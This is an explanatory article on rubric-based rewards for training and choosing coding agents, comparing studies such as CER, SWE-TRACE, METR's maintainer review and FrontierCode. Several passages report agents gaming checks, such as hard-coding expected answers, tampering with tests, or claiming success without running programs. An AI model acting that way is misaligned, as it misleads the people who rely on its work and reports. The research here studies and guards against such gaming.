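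CER also used 52.7% fewer tokens for the agent and judge over the same number of training steps. This figure excludes the earlier attempts, the tests run on them and the teacher's work, so there is a net saving only if developers reuse the rubrics enough. Cutting the attempts too short removed the benefit in fold 0, where agents trained on the first 10, 20 and 30 steps of each attempt solved 48.1%, 48.3% and 49.8% of tasks, no better than the agent trained on tests. In a sample of attempts, the median agent began editing at step 22 and checking its edits at step 28, so a shorter excerpt often shows little more than exploration.

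The small number of training tasks probably helped CER. The agents here trained on 250 tasks, compared with 14,600 generated tasks for the original *Tmax* agents, and the agent rewarded by tests stopped improving early. A reward that lets an agent learn more from each task is useful when tasks are scarce, but its advantage might be smaller with more tasks.

### What 61% agreement can mean

Yao and colleagues compared rubric scores with test results throughout the agent's training. The two agreed on 60.9% of 21,938 pairs, and average agreement ranged from 53.9% to 70.1% over the course of training. Some drop from 72.88% was likely, because the teacher had written the criteria after seeing old attempts, and these were new attempts from a changing agent. The comparison also counts tied rubric scores as disagreements.

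The 39% figure is the share of pairs in which the rubrics and the tests rank the two attempts differently, not the share of correct patches that the rubrics reject. In some pairs, neither attempt solved the task and one just passed more tests. The judge also sees only the first 40 steps, while the tests score the finished patch. An agent can be on the right track at step 40 and ruin its fix at step 60, so even a perfect rubric would disagree with the tests on some pairs. The remaining disagreements could come from bad criteria, errors by the judge or weak tests, and someone would have to read the disputed attempts to tell which, because the agreement rate doesn't distinguish them.

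The training result shows that the disagreements did not, on balance, steer the agent away from passing tests. Because the final scores also came from tests, it can't show that the rubrics credited good work that the tests missed.

Yao and colleagues checked whether agents cheated by rushing to submit or by claiming success without running any program. Agents trained with CER did not rush, with 27.1% of attempts ending within 40 steps compared with 32.7% for *Tmax*. Such claims of success were equally rare under both rewards. These checks would not catch an agent that had learned to do unnecessary work because a criterion rewarded it.

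CER's scores are also unsuitable for comparing attempts of different lengths. Yao and colleagues scored 500 attempts every ten steps with Nemotron 3 Ultra as the judge. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although each attempt's eventual outcome was the same throughout. A filter with a fixed threshold would therefore favour long attempts. CER avoids this problem by comparing attempts cut off at the same step, because selection depends only on the order within a group.

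### Choosing among attempts from stronger agents

A new task has no recorded results to learn from, so for selection, CER retrieves six lessons from other tasks about which criteria separated good attempts from bad ones. A model uses these lessons and the differences between the current attempts to write a rubric. After every 20 steps, the judge picks the most promising attempts, and the agent continues from them in eight new branches.

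Yao and colleagues tested this on all of SWE-bench Verified with two agents, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The other methods in the table choose among eight finished attempts. SWE-RM is the reward model Shum and colleagues trained on test results, and Adaptive Rubrics is a version of the repository-based method in which the rubric writer also sees the attempts.

| Method of choosing | Nemotron 3 Ultra, tasks solved (%) | Qwen 3.6 27B, tasks solved (%) |
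|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| SWE-RM | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| Adaptive Rubrics | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| CER, 60 steps | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| Hidden tests (upper bound) | 76.2 | 78.6 |

Agentic Rubrics performed much worse here than in the original experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues. It closed 24% and 8% of the gap between random choice and the upper bound, compared with 62% and 56% in the original experiments. Two or more attempts tied for the top score on 57.2% of tasks for Nemotron and 88.8% for Qwen. A tie does no harm if all the tied patches are correct, but otherwise the choice among them is arbitrary.

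Part of the decline may come from the setup. The agents apparently wrote their own rubrics, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write theirs and found that weaker rubric writers did much worse. Marks of 0 or 1 also produce more ties than CER's five-point scale. But a strong agent's attempts may all meet the same reasonable list of requirements, and a rubric written before anyone has seen the attempts can easily miss the detail that distinguishes them.

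CER's lead is only partly due to recorded outcomes. Yao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on a sample of 100 tasks. Without the lessons from past tasks, the average result fell by 1.3 points for Nemotron and 2.3 for Qwen. When the model wrote and applied a separate rubric for each attempt instead of comparing the attempts side by side, the average fell by 4.0 and 3.0 points. One point is a single task, so the exact ranking of the parts is uncertain, but comparing attempts seems to matter at least as much as the lessons from past tasks.

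Lessons from a weaker agent can also do harm. Nemotron improved by one or two points with lessons from Qwen's attempts, but Qwen lost five to seven points with lessons from Nemotron's, and did worse than with no lessons at all. Evidently, what distinguishes success from failure for one agent does not necessarily do so for another. This is a problem for any rubric fitted to outcomes, because training on the rubric changes the agent.

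### Outcomes from real use

Recorded outcomes include more than test results. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 38,241 conversations between developers and coding agents. They split these into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the work finished. For about 6% of segments, they knew whether the project had merged the resulting pull request. For about 4%, they could also calculate code survival, the share of the agent's added or changed lines that remained in the final merged version.

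The rubric has 24 features and is the same for every task. Thirteen describe agent behaviour, such as skipping tests, repeating a failed action or making changes nobody requested. Nine describe the user's next message, including its tone and whether it asks the agent to correct or undo its work. The other two cover technical failures. Language models proposed the features by comparing successful and unsuccessful attempts, and experts revised them. OpenAI's o3 then labelled every segment without seeing whether the code had survived.

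On benchmarks, success rates were 15 to 21 points lower when the implementation was incomplete or when testing, debugging or analysis was insufficient. The associations were weaker in real use. One of the clearer warning signs there was a request to remove or undo the work, which was associated with a 13-point lower success rate, measured by code survival.

Wang and colleagues used the labels to train a critic, a small model that reads an attempt and predicts both the 24 features and the chance of success. They rank attempts only by the predicted chance of success. An overstrict feature therefore does less direct damage than in an ordinary rubric, because a correct patch does not automatically lose marks when the agent skips a test. The critic can learn how much each behaviour matters, but it can also learn misleading associations.

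The researchers tested the critic on 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks where some of eight attempts passed and others failed. Picking an attempt at random solved 57.9% of the tasks, picking with a critic trained only to predict code survival solved 63.6%, and picking with the critic that also learned the rubric features solved 73.8%. The features were especially useful across different agents. With them, the critic beat random choice on attempts by both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without them, it still beat random choice on the Sonnet attempts but did 8.1 points worse than random on the Opus attempts.

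The gain depends heavily on how the critic learns from code survival. The best version counted only full survival as success. Another version with the same features was trained to predict the exact share of surviving lines and solved just 45.6%, well below random choice. A critic trained only on benchmark attempts did equally badly, and its predictions of merging and code survival in real use were no better than guesses.

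Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose 3,673 segments for training Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which then solved 47.8% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 46.6%. Training on an equal number of segments whose code had fully survived gave 50.4%. Where a real outcome is available, it seems a better guide than a prediction of it. But a maintainer may rewrite a working fix for style, and a critic trained on that decision would learn to mark down code that meets the specification.

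Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reused the 13 agent behaviours and added 15 of their own in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, a later study of command-line tasks. On average, a judge without access to the results flagged fewer bad behaviours in successful attempts than in failed ones. But an agent can behave better and still fail. When a second model chose each of the agent's actions from several options, even the failed attempts had fewer flagged behaviours (2.7 instead of 3.9 for one agent). Those failures would have scored higher under a reward based on conduct alone.

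### Predicting the outcome without a rubric

If the aim is to predict outcomes, a developer could leave out the criteria and train a model directly on the results. SWE-RM, which is trained this way, reads a full attempt and answers YES or NO to whether the patch would pass the tests. The score is the probability of YES relative to NO. Using it to choose among 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

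This takes a lot of labelled data. Shum and colleagues found that models trained on more than 20,000 attempts generally got better at selection as the number of candidates grew, while those trained on fewer than 5,000 could get worse. Wang and colleagues had only 4,266 training segments with code survival labels, which helps to explain why the extra rubric labels were so valuable. A rubric also records which criteria lowered a patch's score, whereas SWE-RM has no criteria to inspect or remove when it rejects a correct patch.

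Yao and colleagues suspect that SWE-RM also transfers poorly, because Shum and colleagues trained it mainly on attempts by older Qwen models. They cite the fact that it trails CER by more on Nemotron than on Qwen 3.6. But SWE-RM's gain over random choice was almost the same for both agents, at 3.0 and 3.1 points, so this comparison is weak evidence of poor transfer.

As the only reward in reinforcement learning, SWE-RM produced faster early progress than tests but weaker results later on, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in its scores. They did best by combining the two. If s is SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, the combined reward is

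$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the patch passes the tests} \\ s & \text{if it fails} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish} \end{cases}$$

An attempt that fails the tests can never receive a higher reward than one that passes, however highly SWE-RM scores it. The agent trained on this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained on tests alone.

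## The case for keeping tests in charge and using rubrics only to rank

Other researchers apply the principle behind Shum and colleagues' combined reward to rubrics. They accept that tests miss things but treat a passing test suite as better evidence of a correct patch than a model's judgment. The rubric then only has to rank attempts that the tests score the same.

If "the tests pass" is one criterion in a rubric, it has to outweigh all the others combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under a weighted sum, a model can miss a critical requirement and make up the lost points by meeting several easy ones. A coding agent could therefore fail the tests and recover the points with small edits in the right file.

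### A reward with a margin

*SWE-TRACE*, from the Chinese phone maker vivo, gives the tests that much weight. If s is an attempt's rubric score, between 0 and 1, and g is a fixed number between ½ and 1, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-g)\,s & \text{if the patch fails the tests} \\ g + (1-g)\,s & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

A failing attempt receives at most 1 − g, when s = 1, and a passing attempt receives at least g, when s = 0. Since g is more than ½, every passing attempt scores higher than every failing one, by at least 2g − 1. If g were 0.7, for example, failing attempts would receive between 0 and 0.3 and passing attempts between 0.7 and 1. The paper gives the range for g but not the value used in training.

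This is the same as a weighted rubric in which "the tests pass" has weight g and all the other criteria share the remaining 1 − g. Apart from its penalty for unfinished attempts, the SWE-RM reward is twice the formula above with g set to exactly ½, and the doubling makes no difference under GRPO. That setting is borderline because the guaranteed gap between passing and failing attempts is zero, so a failing attempt with a perfect score on everything else would tie with a passing attempt that scored zero on everything else.

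The three patches for the SymPy bug show what the margin can and can't correct. An overstrict criterion in the rubric put the incorrect Patch B ahead of the correct Patch A. The rewards below assume g = 0.7.

| Patch | Rubric score | Reward with thorough tests | Reward with the actual hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| B (wrong) | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| C (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

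Patch B would fail thorough tests, and the margin would then override the rubric's mistake. But Patch B passes the actual test, and it ranks first because the rubric alone determines the order among passing patches.

### What the SWE-TRACE rubric measures

The case for ranking successes as well as failures is that tests give the same reward to an agent that finds the fault quickly and one that takes many unnecessary steps. *SWE-TRACE* argues that training on tests alone can therefore lead to "trajectory inflation", in which agents learn to reread files and repeat checks because the extra steps don't reduce their reward.

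The researchers had the model MiniMax 2.5 write a rubric for each training task, then fine-tuned the rubric generator on these examples. The generator takes the bug report, the repository and the test suite as inputs, so it has information that the coding agent lacks.

Some criteria name the files, classes or functions that a fix should involve. Others describe the edit, such as changing a particular function or preserving some property of the code. The rest concern whether the agent locates the fault, edits the code and then checks the result, without repeating checks needlessly or taking an unreasonable number of steps.

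A trained reward model reads the completed attempt and the rubric and produces the score s. It learned from pairs of attempts at the same task. In some pairs, one attempt passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both were plausible, and MiniMax 2.5 preferred one of them after consulting the rubric. For a preferred attempt τ⁺ and a rejected attempt τ⁻, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(\tau^+) - s(\tau^-)\big)$$

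where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred attempt's score rises above the other's.

An overstrict criterion can affect this score twice, because the reward model takes the criterion as input and was also trained on preferences based on similar criteria. The pairs with different test results provide some protection. If sound alternatives often passed while attempts in the expected file failed, the reward model could learn to give the file criterion less weight.

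The training tasks may also make such criteria look safer than they are. The researchers created the bugs by having a model break working functions that the tests cover, and kept about 60,000 of 140,000 candidates from 77 repositories. The natural place to repair such a bug is the function the model broke, but real bugs can often be fixed in more than one place.

### What the rubric added

To isolate the rubric's effect, the researchers trained two copies of each agent from the same starting point, one using only test rewards and one using the margin reward. They did this for agents based on Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, and evaluated them on SWE-bench Verified.

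| Training | 4B agent, solved (%) | 4B agent, tokens per task | 30B agent, solved (%) | 30B agent, tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.8 | | 59.2 | |
| Tests only | 36.2 | 29,800 | 61.1 | 30,600 |
| Tests and rubric | 38.9 | 26,800 | 63.5 | 27,600 |

Compared with training on tests alone, training with the rubric raised the 4B agent's score by 2.7 points and the 30B agent's by 2.4, or 12 to 14 tasks out of 500, and cut token use by about a tenth. Much of the 4B agent's improvement comes from avoiding a loss, since training on tests alone left it 1.6 points below its starting point, while training with the rubric took it 1.1 points above. The 30B agent is better evidence for the method, because both rewards improved it and the rubric more than doubled the gain.

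The experiment compares the whole rubric with no rubric, so the gain could come from any of its parts. A limit on steps would explain the lower token use even if the criteria about files had no effect. The reward model also helps choose which earlier steps the agent keeps in memory when its history grows too long, which may account for some of the improvement. Comparing this rubric with a version that leaves out the expected files would show whether naming them helps.

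*SWE-TRACE* also uses the reward model after training, to choose among possible next actions while the agent works. This raised the 30B agent from 63.5% to 71.2% and took 36.5 minutes per task. Running several complete attempts and choosing one reached 69.9% and took 63.8 minutes. But while the agent is still working, there is no test result to check the score against, so an overstrict criterion could turn the agent away from a sound repair before it has written any code.

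### Ranking failures or ranking successes

The idea of a margin appeared earlier in work on mathematics. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combined a program that checks final answers with a reward model that grades whole solutions. Solutions the program rejects receive rewards in a narrow band around 0, and those it accepts receive rewards in a band around 1. The reward model determines the position within each band.

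A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 2,000 problems whose answers a program could check. Training on the checker and the reward model together gave an average of 62.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.3 for the checker alone and 56.4 for the reward model alone. For these easily checked problems, narrow bands extending only 0.05 to either side worked best. Wider bands let in more of the reward model's errors.

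Ranking the failures helped more than ranking the successes. When Tao and colleagues graded only the failures and gave every success the same reward, the score on hard-to-check problems rose from 62.2 to 68.4. If this carried over to code, developers would have a simple way to limit the harm from overstrict rubrics. They could rank only the failed attempts and reward all passing patches equally, so that no criterion could lower a passing patch's reward.

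Dong and colleagues at Xiaomi do the reverse and rank only the patches that pass. That makes sense if the aim is better code rather than more solved tasks, but it lets any fault in the grader affect the rewards for passing patches. Ranking failed patches is also difficult, because a tidy attempt may be no closer to a solution. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) sets strict conditions for adjusting the rewards of wrong answers in mathematics. When every answer in a group is wrong, an answer qualifies only if it gets full marks for sound derivation, a supported conclusion and relevance, and the adjustment applies only if at least half the group qualifies.

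### Choosing each step before the tests run

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, from ByteDance and ETH Zurich, uses rubrics earlier, while the agent is still producing an attempt for training. The agent proposes several possible next actions, a judge scores each one from 0 to 4 on four human-written rubrics, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The tests run when the attempt is complete, and the agent is trained to imitate only the attempts that pass.

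The four rubrics have equal weight and apply to every task. One rewards following a set workflow, which includes running the existing tests and writing a script that reproduces the bug. Another rewards useful new information, and a third rewards good strategy, such as ruling out dead ends. The last penalises syntax errors, repeated failures and irrelevant actions.

In a second version, the judge compares segments of five or seven steps, along with their results. Segments are easier to tell apart than single actions, but bad habits can persist within a segment until the next choice.

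The researchers used two ByteDance models, one with 36 billion parameters as the agent and seed-1.6-thinking as the judge. Each training set contained 500 attempts at tasks from three public collections, excluding tasks the agent already solved every time. For comparison, one agent trained on attempts selected for passing the tests, without using the judge. The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, including how often the agents made avoidable errors, such as opening files that don't exist.

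| Training data | Tasks solved (%) | Attempts that ran tests (%) | Attempts with avoidable errors (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 28.0 | 76.6 | | |
| Passed the tests | 36.6 | 81.7 | 32.7 | 35.2 |
| Best of 3 actions, then passed | 39.3 | 86.9 | 31.3 | 34.3 |
| Best of 5 actions, then passed | 42.6 | 87.8 | 27.8 | 32.0 |
| Best of 3 seven-step segments, then passed | 40.2 | 89.6 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
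| Best of 3 five-step segments, then passed | 40.5 | 87.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 |

Every version with the judge did better than training on test results alone, by 2.7 to 6.0 points. The agents also partly adopted the workflow that the rubrics were meant to encourage. The agent trained on the best of five actions wrote a script to reproduce the bug in 9.8% of attempts, compared with 6.6% for the agent trained without the judge, but it created new tests slightly less often.

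The method still helped a stronger agent, which solved 48.0% of tasks after the researchers added 500 attempts by Claude Opus 4 to its earlier training. Further training on attempts that passed the tests lowered this to 46.8%, while the best-of-three version raised it to 50.6%. The judge model can solve only 43% of the tasks itself, so the researchers conclude that a judge need not be a better programmer than the agent it guides.

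But this judge sees the reference patch. It is instructed to note which files the patch changes and to consider whether the agent is moving towards "the real solution". Checking progress towards a known answer is much easier than recognising a good step without one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the patch rather than the rubrics, and the paper doesn't test the judge without the patch.

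The reference patch can also lead the judge to reject other solutions. Suppose an agent starts a sound repair in a different file, and the judge discards that action at the third step. The tests never run on that repair, and it is left out of the training data, even though every attempt that remains has passed the tests. The margin reward would only have taken a few marks off the same repair.

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, tries to prevent this through the judge's instructions. Its judge can also see the reference patch and the names of the tests that a fix must make pass, but may use them only to assess whether the agent's own tests were relevant and thorough. The instructions forbid the judge to grade how closely the agent's edit matches the reference, or to penalise the agent for not running tests hidden from it. Checks that the agent wrote or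 ran account for 85% of the score, and the fix accounts for the other 15%.

This kind of rubric specifies little about where the repair should go, but a correct patch can still lose marks if the agent hardly tested it. The Microsoft agent solved 69.7% of SWE-bench Verified after training with this reward, up from 61.4% for the base model. Most of that gain may not depend on the rubric, because another version reached 69.3% by combining test results with word-by-word guidance from a larger model.

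### One score for a whole answer

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, which is mainly about mathematics but includes an experiment on code. They took 12,000 stand-alone programming problems and had a strong model compare correct and flawed solutions to each, then write a rubric from the differences. They used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B in two ways. The whole-answer method, modelled on Gunjal and colleagues' work, merges the verdicts on the rubric's criteria into one reward. The step-wise method assigns each verdict to the part of the answer it concerns. They trained a third copy of the model on test results with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

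| Reward in training | LiveCodeBench v6 (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | TACO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.93 | 80.49 | 68.78 | 12.59 |
| Tests | 40.07 | 87.80 | 77.25 | 30.69 |
| Whole-answer rubric | 40.93 | 87.80 | 75.13 | 29.52 |
| Step-wise rubric | 41.93 | 87.98 | 76.60 | 30.72 |

The whole-answer rubric did worse than tests on two of the four benchmarks, tied on one and beat them by less than a point on the fourth. The step-wise version beat the whole-answer version on all four, but its only clear gain over tests was 1.9 points on LiveCodeBench. Tests alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained model.

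According to Xie and colleagues, a single score is weak because it treats good and bad steps alike. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics solutions, 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct, and 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong. A reward for the whole answer discourages those correct steps and encourages those wrong ones. The margin reward has the same limitation because it also gives each attempt only one number.

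The step-wise method first calculates the usual advantage from test correctness, then adds a separate rubric adjustment to each step. This protects the main signal from the rubric's errors, but it doesn't guarantee that tests outweigh the rubric. The two parts have the same typical size, so the method can still encourage a good step in a failed answer.

The mathematics experiments also show how rewarding careful conduct can go wrong. After training on the whole-answer rubric, the model averaged 25.4 self-correcting phrases per answer on one competition, up from 0.9. With the step-wise version, it averaged 14.8. By contrast, the agents in *SWE-TRACE* and *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* became more economical, probably because those rubrics penalise wasted steps.

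The tasks involve short programs rather than repairs to large repositories, and the agent was small. The result is still a warning that adding a rubric to a good test-based reward can make training worse.

### When the rubric expects a different file

Even a rubric used only for ranking can penalise a correct fix if a criterion names the expected file and the fix is made in another. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but received low rubric scores, and judged 46% of the failed criteria to be of little use. Some over-specified the fix, while others were redundant or conflicted with the specification.

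Defenders of the margin can reply that it limits how much an overstrict criterion can lower the reward. If a criterion carries a share w of the rubric's weight, failing it lowers a weighted-sum reward by at most (1 − g)w. The overstrict SymPy criterion has 3 of the rubric's 10 points, so with g at 0.7, failing it lowers Patch A's reward by 0.09. Passing attempts score at least 0.4 higher than failing ones, so in a group that contains both, a valid alternative like Patch A still ranks above every failing attempt.

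This protection depends on the group containing both passing and failing attempts. When every attempt passes, only the rubric separates them, and GRPO magnifies small differences in their rubric scores. Groups in which all attempts passed or all failed were common in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

Developers can reduce the number of groups in which every attempt gets the same test result. For training on test results, Peng and colleagues generate up to 16 attempts per task and try to select eight of which three to five passed. Combining this with a margin reward would ensure that test results influenced the ranking in most groups. It would also require discarding some attempts and using more compute on hard tasks, where few attempts pass.

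The margin also offers no protection when every attempt fails. Suppose one agent has nearly completed a sound repair in an unexpected file, while another has made a useless edit in the expected one. The file criterion scores the second agent higher, and there is no passing attempt to outweigh it. Even a correct patch can be among the failures if the hidden test is too strict. In the scikit-learn task, the margin would rank a patch that made `copy` work below every patch that printed the expected warning.

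## The case for demanding more than passing tests: would a maintainer merge it?

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes it accepts, treat passing the tests as only the first requirement for a patch because they will have to read, extend and repair the code for years. Methods that prioritize tests treat passing them as the most important thing a patch can do. If an agent's work has to satisfy maintainers, a rubric should be stricter than the tests so that it catches patches that work but that no maintainer would merge.

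### What maintainers refuse

The main evidence comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The agents used five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they would for a real contribution, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

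Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 human-written reference patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was 24.2 points below their test pass rate (34.9 points without the adjustment). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

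Some of the refused patches did not properly fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch the first two faults, so only the complaints about code quality support demanding more than correct behaviour. Claude Opus 4 differed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly in having fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models by the maintainers' standards.

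The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. They rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there, so many rejections of human patches were over finishing touches. When METR counted agent patches that met the same 80% threshold as passing, the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores. Minor flaws therefore don't explain most of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions.

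The setup could have biased the comparison in either direction. Maintainers may have recognised some of the old human patches, which would raise the 68% baseline and make the agents look worse. But METR also removed stray debugging files from the agents' patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the agents look better. A more serious limitation is that each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. An agent might have been able to fix a rejected patch after a single review comment, and METR does not claim that agents cannot produce mergeable work.

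Approval by a maintainer doesn't guarantee that code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Nine either didn't significantly improve performance on the main workload or made it worse, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. So even a rubric that perfectly predicted merging would need to be used alongside tests.

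### How developers reward quality

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, was already using rubrics for code quality in 2025. Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that a model trained only on tests has no incentive to write good code. They call the result "AI slop", code that is too long and full of needless error handling.

Teo and colleagues trained the model SWE-1.5 with three kinds of grader, often on the same task. Ordinary tests check correctness, and rubrics assess the quality of the code and the approach. The third grader is an agent that opens the finished product in a web browser and tries its features. Senior engineers and open-source maintainers helped design the tasks, and experts then looked for ways to cheat the graders. Teo and colleagues do not compare SWE-1.5 with a copy trained on tests alone, so the rubrics' effect is unknown. They describe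 the training as relatively small in scale and expect larger effects on code quality in later models.

A coding agent's benchmark score can rise while the agent becomes more tiresome to use. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-1.6 scored 11% higher than its predecessor, SWE-1.5, on SWE-bench Pro and stopped writing unnecessary tests and documentation. But it overthought problems, checked its own work excessively and searched the code with complicated shell commands, which a user might have to approve every 10 to 20 seconds. The researchers attribute such habits to large-scale reinforcement learning, and the benchmark doesn't measure them.

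Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, describes a reward for correctness, brevity and sound engineering in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), along with additional rewards for coding style and communication. Cursor's researchers added some rewards only after they saw the model develop a bad habit, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. The report doesn't call these rewards rubrics, but like rubrics, they cover more than passing tests.

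Cursor also changed how the agent learns from small differences in quality. Suppose eight attempts all pass the tests and, with a style reward included, four score 1.00 and four score 0.98. Standard GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had passed and four had failed. Cursor leaves out the division, so the advantages are only +0.01 and −0.01. A mistaken style criterion then has much less influence on training when all the patches are correct.

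*KAT-Coder-V2.5*, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, calls passing tests "necessary but not sufficient". In some passing attempts, the agent had hard-coded the expected answers or tampered with the tests. So when the developers select attempts to learn from, they also score how well the agent follows the project's conventions and how small it keeps the patch. In reinforcement learning, the tests carry the most weight, and the rubric covers how the agent diagnoses the fault, checks its fix and uses its tools.

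An ordinary model did not apply this rubric strictly enough, so the developers trained a judge on attempts in which people had marked each violation. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* defines the judge's reward as the share of marked violations it finds, minus a penalty for each unmarked violation it reports. On a clean attempt, reporting a violation can only lower the reward. The penalty discourages the judge from reporting too many violations, but it can't correct a rule that is too strict.

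### FrontierCode's blockers

Cognition has also built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source developers for projects they maintain. The developers spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote its grading criteria themselves. Some criteria run tests or check which files changed. For others, a language model judges the code, for instance on whether it follows the project's conventions.

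Each criterion is either a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, such as wrong behaviour, poor performance or changes outside the task's scope. Non-blockers cover matters such as style and readability that would not necessarily prevent a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch receives the usual weighted score.

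This rule gives a quality criterion far more influence than the margin reward does, because a working patch that fails one design blocker receives zero, the same as a patch that doesn't compile.

At launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. On the 50 hardest, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and the best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8%. Because one blocker can cancel everything else, these scores do not measure how much of the code failed to work.

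Scores have since risen. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. The table compares scores on version 2.0 with scores on the hardest 100 tasks of version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 |
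| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 |

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's model with a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, compared with 44.2% for Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained it from. Epoch AI, an independent research group, has a page about the benchmark, *FrontierCode 1.1*, but the figures there come from Cognition's leaderboard. According to the credits for SWE-1.6, five of the outside contributors whom Lu and colleagues thank had also worked on data and tools for Cognition's agents. Those agents may have learned the preferences of people who helped shape the benchmark.

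If so, the advantage did not carry over to the next set of maintainers' rubrics. SWE-2 ranked third of the six models on version 1.1 and last on version 2.0. The larger tasks may have been too hard for it, or its training may have suited the earlier criteria better.

### Two ways to print a warning

Lu and colleagues give an example of a patch that works but fails a blocker. The project, jsonschema, is written in C++ and prints warnings from many places. The task asks the agent to "encapsulate all warning logs" in a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and to use it for every warning in the project. The function must add the prefix `warning:` and always print to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages.

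Some warnings run over several lines. The blocker requires the whole message to go through the new function, as in this shortened version:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
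std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the output would give the same result for both. Lu and colleagues object that Claude's version assumes `LOG_WARNING()` will always write to standard error. If the maintainers later changed the function to write to a log file, the first line of each warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen.

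There is a good case that the request already implied this demand. It required all warning logs to go through one function, and the second line of a warning is part of the warning. Developers usually write such a function so they can change how warnings work in one place, and Claude's version defeats that purpose. The function also returns the output stream, so a C++ programmer would expect to add further lines to it. A competent developer could work this out without a rule about multi-line messages.

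The case against the blocker also starts from the request, which says that warnings always go to standard error. Claude's assumption is therefore correct for this task and would cause trouble only if someone later changed that rule. The request is to replace messages of the form `warning: <message>`, and only the first line of a multi-line warning has that prefix. The accompanying guidelines cover tests, formatting and branches but don't mention multi-line warnings. A human contributor who made the same choice would probably get a review comment and fix it in a few minutes.

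The word "all" makes the demand reasonable, but the penalty is harder to defend. The criterion is a blocker, so it treats a working patch as worthless over a fault that many reviewers might consider a matter of style. A non-blocker would only take some marks off.

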